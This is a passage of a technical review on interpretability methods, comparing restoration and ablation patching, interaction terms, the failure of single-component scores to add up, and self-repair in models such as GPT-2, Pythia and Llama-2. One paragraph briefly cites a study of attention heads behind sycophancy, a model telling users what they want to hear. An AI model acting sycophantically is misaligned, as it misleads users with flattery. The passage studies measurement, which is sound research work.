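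Ablation identifies the embeddings of the two words, the head and the neuron as necessary, while restoration identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel", but the next word is still random, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already contains the result of combining the two clean words. More generally, a restored activation carries the results of all the clean computation that led to it, so a late component can get a high restoration score because of what earlier components computed.

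A restored component also depends on whatever still works in the corrupted run. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) studies how three vision-language models answer questions about the relative positions of two objects, such as whether one is to the left or right of the other. The corrupted run used the same question with an image in which the two objects had swapped places. In Gemma3-4B, the highest restoration score for a single head was 1.0, meaning that restoring this head alone brought back the clean preference.

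They then ranked the heads by restoration score, kept only the top ones, and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. In all three models, almost none of the behaviour remained for most group sizes. More than half remained only when they kept 71% to 100% of the heads. Yet ablating just the top 7 of the 832 language-model heads in Ministral3-3B left less than 10% of the behaviour.

Stöhr and colleagues call a group of heads "sufficient" if it works when the outputs of all other heads are replaced with their averages. This is a much harder test than restoration. In the restoration experiment, the other heads still process an image of the same objects and answer the same question, so the restored head only has to supply the information that differs between the two images.

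### Searching for circuits in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which C is the sum of its inputs. If A contributes 1 and B contributes 1.5, then C is 2.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Restoring A raises C from 0 to 1, and ablating A lowers it from 2.5 to 1.5, so the effect of A is 1 in both cases.

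Ablation finds every input of AND and ADDER gates, while restoration finds every input of OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues point out that most automated searches for circuits use ablation and so recover OR gates only in part. Some of these searches remove connections one after another and don't put them back. In an OR gate with two inputs, such a search can remove the first input it tries without any effect, but must then keep the other. Two searches of the same model can therefore return different circuits if they try the inputs in a different order.

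Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both ablation and restoration. A connection that matters only under ablation belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods and three tasks, including IOI.

Removing the combined circuits from the model damaged its behaviour more than removing ablation-only circuits with the same number of connections. The combined circuits also varied less between searches with different random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two ablation-only circuits differed in about 22 more connections than two combined circuits did under greedy search, and in about 90 more under a search that learned which connections to keep.

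However, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the ablation-only ones, and restoration-only circuits were less faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better, and they describe the contribution as mainly theoretical. The similar faithfulness of the combined and ablation-only circuits is expected, because one input is enough to keep an OR gate working. A circuit can leave out the other inputs and still reproduce the model's behaviour, so a test of faithfulness alone can't reveal the omission.

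The AND and OR labels found on the IOI task make sense given what the heads do. AND gates mostly combine inputs from different classes of heads. For example, an induction head needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly combine inputs from the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

Whether a connection counts as important depends on a cutoff. If the ablation search keeps many more connections than the restoration search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by making both circuits about the same size. The number of gates of each type still depended on the search method. The greedy search found about as many OR connections as AND or ADDER ones, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The labels for individual connections are therefore more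 informative than any estimate of how common OR gates are in GPT-2.

The labels are also useful outside circuit discovery. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to help estimate whether two tasks compete for the same components during fine-tuning, since a model can lose one input of an OR gate if another remains.

Even when components' contributions simply add up, a component can be sufficient to reverse a model's decision without being necessary for the original one. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for models that decide yes or no by the sign of a sum. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on one input and +1 on another, so that the sums are −1 and 2. Copying one component's value from the second input into the first gives 0.5 and reverses the decision. Deleting one component on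 the first input gives −0.5 and doesn't. Copying changes the sum by 1.5, the difference between the component's two values, while deletion changes it by 0.5, the size of the component's value on the first input. Khemais shows that neither quantity limits how large the other can be.

Restoration and ablation can disagree in this example even without deletion. If the input with sum 2 is the clean one, replacing one component's value there with its corrupted value also gives 0.5, a drop of 1.5, so the restoration and ablation effects are equal in size. But restoring either component is sufficient to make the decision positive, while neither is necessary to keep it positive. A researcher who reports only whether the answer changed would therefore find an effect from restoration and none from ablation.

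### The interaction with the rest of the model

Most components in real models don't behave like perfect gates, so it is useful to measure how far the two effects differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction, INT, as the ablation effect minus the restoration effect:

INT = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

= Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

They call the restoration effect the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the ablation effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), so that

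NIE = PIE + INT.

The names can confuse readers of the wider literature, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what Judea Pearl introduced in 2001 as the natural indirect effect.

For input A in the three gates, the formula gives:

| Gate | Restoration effect (PIE) | Ablation effect (NIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
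| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A positive interaction (INT) means the component helps more when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative one means it helps less.

The interaction arises because every component in a transformer has a bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream that enters its layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Suppose h is the output of X and b is what arrives through the bypass, both in the clean run, and h′ and b′ are their corrupted values. Later layers receive the sum of the two. If Ψ is the function that turns this sum into the output measure, then

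INT = Ψ(b + h) − Ψ(b + h′) − Ψ(b′ + h) + Ψ(b′ + h′).

For example, let h′, b′, h and b be scalars, with h′ = b′ = 0, h = 1 and b = 2, and let Ψ square its input. Restoring X changes the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Ablating X changes it from 9 to 4, an effect of 5. The interaction is 4, because the same increase in input raises the square more when the input is already large. If Ψ multiplied its input by 3 instead, the effect would be 3 whether X was restored or ablated, and the interaction would be 0.

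For a smooth Ψ, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δₓᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δₓ‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here δₓ = h − h′ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B = b − b′ is the change in the bypass. The matrix ∇²Ψ contains the second derivatives of Ψ, which describe its curvature, and H̄ is the average of that matrix over the region between the four runs. The bound is therefore the product of how much the change of prompt moves the component, how much it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is between the runs. In the squaring example these factors are 1, 2 and 2, and their product is 4.

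The interaction is zero if the component or the bypass has the same value in both runs, or if their effects on the output are additive, for example because Ψ is linear apart from a constant. Zero interaction is common in models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models from a benchmark for circuit-discovery methods, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair they tested. Success on these models therefore does not show that a method can handle the interaction that makes the two directions disagree in trained models.

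The decomposition only works if the ablation uses values from the corrupted run. If a researcher ablates with averages or zeros, the gap between the two effects also includes the difference in replacement values, as in Khemais's example.

### How much the directions disagree on the IOI task

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

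In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. These results fit the bound, since a smaller change to the prompt should change both the component and the bypass less.

For IOI with unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Spearman's correlation gives the order of heads with almost no effect as much weight as the order of the most important heads, so these low values alone don't show that the most important heads change.

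The scores of individual heads in GPT-2 small are clearer evidence. Each score is an average over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has unrelated names, and the ranks are out of 144 heads. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Head | Class | Restoration effect (rank) | Ablation effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
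| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | +0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |

The three name movers are the top three heads by restoration, while the heads that detect the repeated name and pass on that information rank high only by ablation. Whether a head appears to help with the task at all can also depend on whether it is restored or ablated. Restoring head 9.6 helps the model more than restoring any other head except 9.9, yet ablating 9.6 strengthens the model's preference for the right name.

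The task explains much of this pattern. The corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names instead of "Mary" and "John". Restoring a duplicate-token head brings back the signal that a name occurs twice, but the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring head 9.9 brings back the copied name. In the clean run, "Mary" is available and the model relies on the signal to avoid "John", so ablating the duplicate-token head hurts performance. Ablating head 9.9 hurts performance less than its restoration effect suggests, partly because other heads compensate for its absence.

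The restoration effect also varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average. The averages are precise because there are so many pairs, but they don't reliably predict what a head does on any particular prompt.

### Is one direction the right one?

On the IOI task, restoration misses more of the known circuit than ablation does, although it might seem the better measure because it leaves out the interaction. Of the 26 heads with the highest restoration effects, 14 belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, compared with 19 of the 26 heads with the highest ablation effects.

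Restoration misses eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, as well as S-inhibition head 8.6. Ablation ranks all of these in its top 26 but misses name mover 9.6 and four of the eight backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank higher by restoration (4th to 12th) than by ablation (15th to 128th).

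The two top-26 lists together contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other three have clearly negative effects in both directions, and sorting the restoration effects by absolute size would place all three in the top seven. However, both lists also include heads outside the circuit, with 12 on the restoration list and 7 on the ablation list.

The comparison may also favour ablation, because the baseline is Wang and colleagues' circuit, which they tested by ablation. Ablation's advantage also depends on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt swaps the names instead of using unrelated ones, ablation leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which it ranks second when the names are unrelated.

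There is a more basic reason not to treat restoration as a component's true contribution. The word "pure" suggests an effect that doesn't depend on context, but restoration measures the effect of X while everything else is corrupted. That is also a context, and usually a less natural one for the behaviour under study. The equation NIE = PIE + INT makes ablation look like restoration with something added, but it can equally be written as

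PIE = NIE − INT.

Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts does not change INT, so the researcher's choice of starting run determines which effect includes the interaction. The component has the same effect in both contexts only when INT is zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also recommend using the interaction as evidence rather than trying to eliminate it. A head with almost no restoration effect and a positive interaction, such as 3.0, contributes only when other parts of the model are in their clean state. A head with a large restoration effect and a negative interaction, such as 9.9, can produce the behaviour but matters less when the rest of the model is working. Measuring both effects takes only twice as many patched runs, but the result doesn't identify which other components a head depends on.

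Whether to ablate or restore first depends on the question. Ablation is the better choice for finding what the model relies on when it performs a task normally. To find an activation that carries the missing information, restoration is more suitable, and it can also reveal components whose loss the model would make up for. A null result from only one of these methods isn't enough to dismiss a component.

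### Disagreements in other models

Restoring and ablating a component also give different results outside language models. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables from a set of labelled rows. The version used has 18 layers, each with three attention heads that combine information from different columns. In one test, the model had to predict y = a × b + c.

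The three heads looked about equally important under restoration, with largest effects of 0.228σ for head 0, 0.196σ for head 1 and 0.228σ for head 2. Under ablation, head 2's largest effect was 0.076σ, about five times the largest effect of head 0 or head 1. Head 2 had its largest effect at layer 6 under restoration and at layer 0 under ablation. These are two different components, since each layer has its own heads.

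On a second task, in which the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 inputs, head 0 had its largest restoration effect at layer 5 and its largest ablation effect at layer 15. Gupta and colleagues used only these two artificial datasets and caution against generalising from them. The gap between restoration and ablation effects may not be due entirely to interaction, because it depends on what values replaced the heads' outputs in the ablation runs. Still, a researcher using only restoration would have had no reason to single out head 2 at layer 0.

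A different kind of disagreement appears when researchers use patching to decide where to repair a model. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) examined why language models fail on prompts with typos and similar errors. For each layer, they measured how far the errors changed the model's internal state, how often restoring the clean state corrected the answer, and how well an adapter (a small set of trainable weights) could repair the damage there.

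Labiosa and colleagues treated the patching results as reliable only if restoring all layers at once corrected at least 80% of the failures. Two of their five main models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, met this threshold. In both, restoration tended to help most in the layers where the errors had changed the internal state least, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. In Phi-3.5, restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8, while the size of the change best separated failures from successes in layers 28 to 32. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so they estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent data points.

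In separate experiments on mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, Labiosa and colleagues found that adapters did the most damage at the layers that the other measurements had singled out. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that an adapter in an early layer also disturbs every later layer when the prompt contains no errors. They found such disturbances in all four models they checked, and the earliest adapters caused the largest disturbances. Restoring a clean activation avoids this problem because it inserts a state that the later layers already process correctly, whereas an adapter has to produce a suitable state for every prompt.

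## Why the effects of single components do not add up to the effect of a group

Researchers usually want to know which group of components produces a behaviour, but they tend to measure components one at a time. In a typical study, they patch each attention head alone, rank the heads by score, and treat the top ten or twenty as a unit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that nearly every study in the field uses scores from individual components to choose or ablate sets of them.

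Adding up the scores is valid only if a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects. Selecting the top scorers requires only that no other group of the same size does much better. Either assumption can fail when the effect of one component depends on whether another is patched. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their single scores and sums those scores. The sum may not match the true effect, because later parts of the network can respond nonlinearly, so the paper also patches the selected heads together in one run.

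### An exact formula for the effect of a group

Let D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S) be the drop in the output measure when a researcher ablates every component in the set S. For two components A and B, the interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

xINT(A, B) = D({A, B}) − D({A}) − D({B}).

With a third component C, the joint effect is the sum of three single effects, three pair interactions and one term for all three together:

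D({A, B, C}) = D({A}) + D({B}) + D({C}) + xINT(A, B) + xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C) + xINT(A, B, C).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version:

D(S) = sum of D({i}) over all i in S + sum of xINT(T) over all subsets T of S with at least two members,

where

xINT(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · D(R) over all subsets R of T,

and |T| is the number of components in T.

Inserting the second formula into the first shows why this holds. For a given R, every T that contains R contributes D(R) once, with a plus sign if T has an even number of additional components and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If R is smaller than S, there are as many plus signs as minus signs and the terms cancel, so only D(S) is left.

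*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same decomposition to the model's full list of logits instead of a single output measure. The formula holds for any network because it defines the interactions as the remainders. It is useful for showing how much single scores leave out. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it has 26 single effects and 67,108,837 interactions. The single effects are enough to predict the joint effect only if those interactions are negligible or cancel out.

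### Two components in an AND or an OR arrangement

The AND and OR circuits used to compare restoration and ablation are the simplest examples of nonzero interactions. Each circuit outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Drop in the output | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Ablating B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 |
| Ablating both | 1 | 1 |
| xINT(A, B) | −1 | +1 |

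In the AND arrangement, losing either A or B breaks the behaviour and losing both does no further damage, so the sum of their single effects is too high. In the OR arrangement, the behaviour breaks only when both are lost, so the sum is too low. When components are restored instead, the sum is too low for AND (0 instead of 1) and too high for OR (2 instead of 1).

In both arrangements, xINT has the opposite sign to INT, the interaction between a single component and the rest of the model, because the order of subtraction is reversed. xINT is A's effect when B is ablated minus A's effect when B is clean, so a positive xINT means that each component matters more when the other is ablated.

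### How a chain counts one change twice

The effects of single components also fail to add up when one component feeds another. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) shows this by patching between a base model and a "specialist", a copy fine-tuned on one subject. Both models receive the same prompt, and Asiaee copies activations from the specialist into the base model to measure how much of the specialist's improvement the base model gains. This is a restoration in which the specialist supplies the clean values.

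Suppose that in a chain u → v → z, v copies u and the output z copies v. If u is 0 in the base model and 1 in the specialist, patching u alone changes v and then z to 1, a gain of 1. Patching v alone also gains 1. Patching both gains only 1, because the patch on v overwrites the value v copied from u. The single scores sum to 2 because adding them counts the same change twice, and in a chain of ten such components it would be counted ten times.

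INT does not detect this error. The loss from ablating u exactly equals the gain from restoring it, and the same is true of v, so INT is zero for both. A researcher could find that restoration and ablation have equally large effects for every component and still overestimate a group's effect by a factor of two.

In both the chain and the AND arrangement, ablating either component alone has an effect of 1, and so does ablating both together. Restoration distinguishes the two arrangements because the individual effects add up to less than the joint effect in an AND gate and more than the joint effect in a chain.

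Asiaee proves a more general result using a first-order approximation. For small changes, the gain from patching a set is roughly a sum over its components. Each term is the change in a component's activation times the output's sensitivity to that activation, calculated with the other patched components held fixed. In the chain, this sensitivity is 0 for u and 1 for v, but measured alone, each has a sensitivity of 1. If no patched component feeds another, the two kinds of sensitivity are equal and, to first order, the single scores add up to the gain from patching the set.

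Asiaee's experiments with Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, show that the summed effects of single components can be far from the effect of a large group. The specialists were trained on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that was recovered, measured by the log-probability of the reference answer.

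| Patched components | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.735 | 0.937 | 1.034 |
| All MLP blocks | −1.607 | 0.745 | 1.035 |
| Sum of the two | −0.872 | 1.682 | 2.069 |
| Heads and MLP blocks together | 1.004 | 0.997 | 1.013 |

On PubMedQA, patching either group alone restores the whole improvement, so adding their separate effects counts it twice. On GSM8K, patching only the MLP blocks makes the base model much worse, but patching them together with the heads raises the recovered share from 0.735 with the heads alone to 1.004. Whether the MLP blocks appear to help or harm therefore depends on whether the heads are also patched.

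### Scoring components in batches

A shortcut for computing single scores can introduce the opposite error. To save time, Asiaee scored components in batches, giving each component its own copy of the prompts. In each copy, Asiaee patched that component and held the others in the batch at their base values. If u and v from the chain were in the same batch, u would score 0, because holding v fixed would block u's only path to the output, and v would score 1. These scores add up to the correct total, but u's score does not reflect that patching u alone is enough.

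The batches for Pythia-410M contained either the 32 heads of two layers or all 24 MLP blocks. An MLP block's score therefore left out any effect that passed through a later MLP block. As a check, Asiaee recalculated the scores one layer at a time. In Pythia models, the heads and the MLP block of a layer all receive the same input, so none feeds into another and each recalculated score is the exact effect of one component.

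| Model and subject | Correlation of the two rankings | MLP blocks in the top five, batched / exact | Improvement recovered by the top five, batched / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, GSM8K | 0.82 | 1.3 / 4.7 | 34% / 42% |
| 410M, MMLU | 0.87 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 93% / 97% |
| 410M, PubMedQA | 0.92 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 103% / 98% |
| 1.4B, PubMedQA | 0.96 | 5 / 5 | 94% / 88% |

Asiaee's main finding, that a handful of the 408 components account for most of the improvement on MMLU and PubMedQA, hardly changed between the batched and exact results. On GSM8K, however, the top five components were mostly attention heads in the batched results and almost all MLP blocks in the exact results.

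The improvement may be concentrated in so few components partly because it is simple. About 89% of the improvement on MMLU and 62% on PubMedQA came from the specialist learning to stop after its answer.

### Ablating more heads can do less damage

The IOI circuit offers an example of a group interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated different groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the same 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names that they used to score single heads.

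| Ablated heads | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| Sum of the two | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the formula treats each group as one component, the interaction between them is −2.52.

Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, and the last token is the same in both prompts. Replacing every head's output therefore reproduces the corrupted run at the last token. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should favor neither name strongly in that run, and the drop of 3.68 takes it from a clear preference for "Mary" to roughly none.

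When only the circuit is ablated, the other 118 heads still process the clean prompt and make the model favour "John". Ablating them as well removes this preference and raises the logit difference by about 1.08. With the circuit intact, the same 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Some of them may copy names without checking for repetition, which would favour the name that occurs twice, but the group ablations don't test this.

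Because of this interaction, two defensible ways of measuring how much of the behaviour the circuit explains give different answers. Ablating the circuit removes 129% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs (4.75 / 3.68). Keeping the circuit and ablating everything else preserves 61% of the gap (1 − 1.44 / 3.68). The two percentages would be equal if the effects of ablating the circuit and ablating everything else were additive.

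### Pairs of heads that depend on each other

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured the interaction between each of the circuit's four S-inhibition heads and each of its nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on a signal from the other heads.

The strongest interaction was −0.503, between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablated alone, these heads lower the logit difference by 1.214 and 1.082, a sum of 2.296. Adding the interaction to this sum gives a drop of 1.793 when both are ablated, so ablating either head has less effect once the other is ablated.

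All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. Negative name movers normally lower performance, but how much they lower it depends on the S-inhibition heads. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once head 8.6 is ablated. Measured as drops in logit difference, the single effects are +1.214 for head 8.6 and −1.249 for head 10.7, so adding them predicts almost no change when both are ablated. Including the measured interaction of +0.630 gives a drop of about 0.6.

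The heads that detect the repetition and the negative name movers have interactions of opposite sign with the S-inhibition heads. INT cannot show this difference, because it is positive for both.

Components in a chain can also overlap in function. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", earlier work had described the first MLP blocks of GPT-2 small as a chain. Most pairs of these blocks interacted negatively, as expected in a chain. The second and third blocks were an exception, and they seem to overlap in function. Ablating them separately lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum.

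### All 1,024 subsets of ten heads

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) chose ten heads from the IOI circuit and tested every subset of them. For each subset, they replaced the outputs of the chosen heads outside it with averages and let the rest of the model compute as usual.

For each pair, they compared the benefit of keeping both heads with the sum of the benefits of keeping each one alone, and repeated this for every combination of the other eight heads. They call the largest surplus of the joint benefit over the sum the pair's synergy, and the largest shortfall its redundancy. Because they add heads instead of removing them, synergy corresponds to a negative xINT.

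The strongest synergy was between induction head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 with almost no redundancy. This agrees with the negative interactions Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, was between head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0. Both heads signal the repeated name, but by different routes, so one can partly replace the other.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size. Elsewhere, Aghilar and colleagues report a net synergy of 0.193 for the strongest pair, which is impossible if the four pairs of head 5.5 with an S-inhibition head average 0.380. They also describe pairs of name movers as mainly redundant, although their averages show more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165). Each figure is a maximum over many contexts, so a pair can have high synergy in one context and high redundancy in another.

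Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and previous-token head 4.11 had little or no benefit when kept alone (−0.05, −0.24 and −0.02), but in the most favourable context their benefits rose to 0.53, 0.78 and 0.44. Head 9.9 had no benefit alone even though it had the largest restoration effect of all 144 heads. Restoring it brings in a finished copy of "Mary" from the clean run. When it is kept alone, it has to compute its output while the S-inhibition heads are ablated, so it lacks the signal that directs it away from "John".

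Aghilar and colleagues call this single score equivalent to activation patching, but it differs from ordinary ablation, which removes one head from an intact model. The difference matters because the score depends on how many other heads are ablated. For S-inhibition head 8.6, the score was 0.467 when the other nine heads were ablated, but it fell to 0.017 when they repeated the analysis with 26 heads, ablating the other 25.

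### How far sums miss in other models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of summed and joint effects in *Forbidden Facts*. They told Llama-2 to complete factual statements without using a certain word, and studied how the model suppresses the right answer when it is the forbidden word. They split the final residual stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 parts: the initial vector and the outputs of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. They then scored each part by replacing it in the sum while keeping the other parts fixed.

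Replacing the 35 top-scoring components together suppressed the right answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. Some of the other components strengthen the suppression, and others oppose it. The individual scores added up to less than the joint effect, although the two were close for small sets, especially in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

The remaining explanations for this gap are the model's last step, which rescales the whole residual stream before computing the logits, and the scores of competing words, which also change. Double counting in a chain can't explain the gap because no part could influence another, and the probability curve isn't the cause because the measure was the log-odds of the right answer. Some interaction therefore persists even when a researcher patches only direct contributions to the output.

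In other studies, the sum usually exceeds the group's effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran three ablations in several models: the five strongest induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of the two parts added up to well over the effect of the whole group.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the same in a model trained on data from biological cells. The joint effect was 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs of learned features and 59% for groups of three. Nearly all the groups came from a single biological pathway, where redundancy is likely, but the one group of three that spanned several pathways had a similar ratio, 56%.

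The output measure can also create an apparent interaction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated ten heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the individual effects for one form of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others, which the paper attributes to dependencies between heads. But it measured effects by KL divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities. For small changes, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, ablating both gives about four times the divergence of ablating one, or twice the sum of the individual effects, even though the heads don't interact. The ratios above 1 are therefore weak evidence of dependence.

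### When adding is a fair approximation

The effects of single components are most likely to add up to the effect of the group when the group is small, its members work in parallel, and the clean and corrupted prompts are similar.

Interactions can matter more in larger groups because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of components. Suppose every component has the same effect, and every pair has an interaction 1% as large as that effect, with all interactions having the same sign. Ignoring interactions among three or more components, the pairwise interactions amount to 2% of the summed effects for 5 components, 17% for 35 and 72% for 144.

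Similar prompts bring the sum of the single effects closer to the group effect for the same reason that they keep INT small. For two components that don't feed each other, halving the change in both roughly halves the single effects but cuts the interaction to about a quarter. Similar prompts don't fix the double counting in a chain, because that error shrinks only as fast as the effects do. The sum can therefore be misleading for a group that spans several layers, even if the two prompts differ by a single word.

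Testing every subset would show how the components' effects combine, but it is feasible only for small groups. Aghilar and colleagues needed about 21 minutes on one processor to test the 1,024 subsets of ten heads, using five samples of 30 prompts. At that speed, testing all subsets of the 26 circuit heads would take about 2.6 years. Testing only pairs takes much less time but misses interactions among three or more components.

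Testing components in pairs can still correct some mistakes made by scoring them one at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a learned feature in Llama-3.2-1B that responds to words starting with J. Its individual score was too low to keep it in the circuit. But it strengthened a later feature that detects given names, so a ranking that included pair interactions kept it.

If a researcher has a group in mind, measuring its joint effect takes only one patched run per prompt. Gong and colleagues also show how to find a component's total interaction with a group without testing the group's subsets. The researcher measures the effect of ablating the component twice, once in the intact model and once with the whole group ablated. The difference between the two effects is the sum of all the interactions that link the component to the group.

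Another option is greedy selection, in which the researcher patches the highest-scoring component, rescores the rest with that patch in place, adds the best of them, and repeats. Asiaee tested this on small transformers in which fine-tuning had changed only three of the 16 heads. In the simplest version of the test, the three heads with the highest single scores had an average overlap of 0.60 with the changed heads, where 1 is a perfect match. Greedy selection reached 0.90, the same as testing every group of three. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only five training runs, but greedy selection also did better than single scores in both harder versions.

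## Backup components that matter only when others are removed

When a researcher ablates a component, later components recompute their outputs, and the new outputs may offset part of the ablation's effect. Researchers call this self-repair. When it happens, ablating components one at a time understates the importance of both the component that normally performs the function and the backup that would replace it, as in an OR arrangement.

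### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three known ones together, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers still ablated, they searched again for heads that influence the output directly and labelled the eight strongest new ones backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copy both names about equally and two attend mainly to "John", the wrong answer.

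Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could favour spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have encouraged it in GPT-2.

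McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared the ablation effect with the direct effect, which is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. In one example, ablating the attention block of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect.

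They found a second kind of compensation in late MLP blocks. These blocks often lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention block that promoted this answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two kinds together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from the MLP blocks.

### What causes it

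Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the right answer's logit.

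Some of the compensation involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining terms larger than before. If S is the divisor in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the ablation, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

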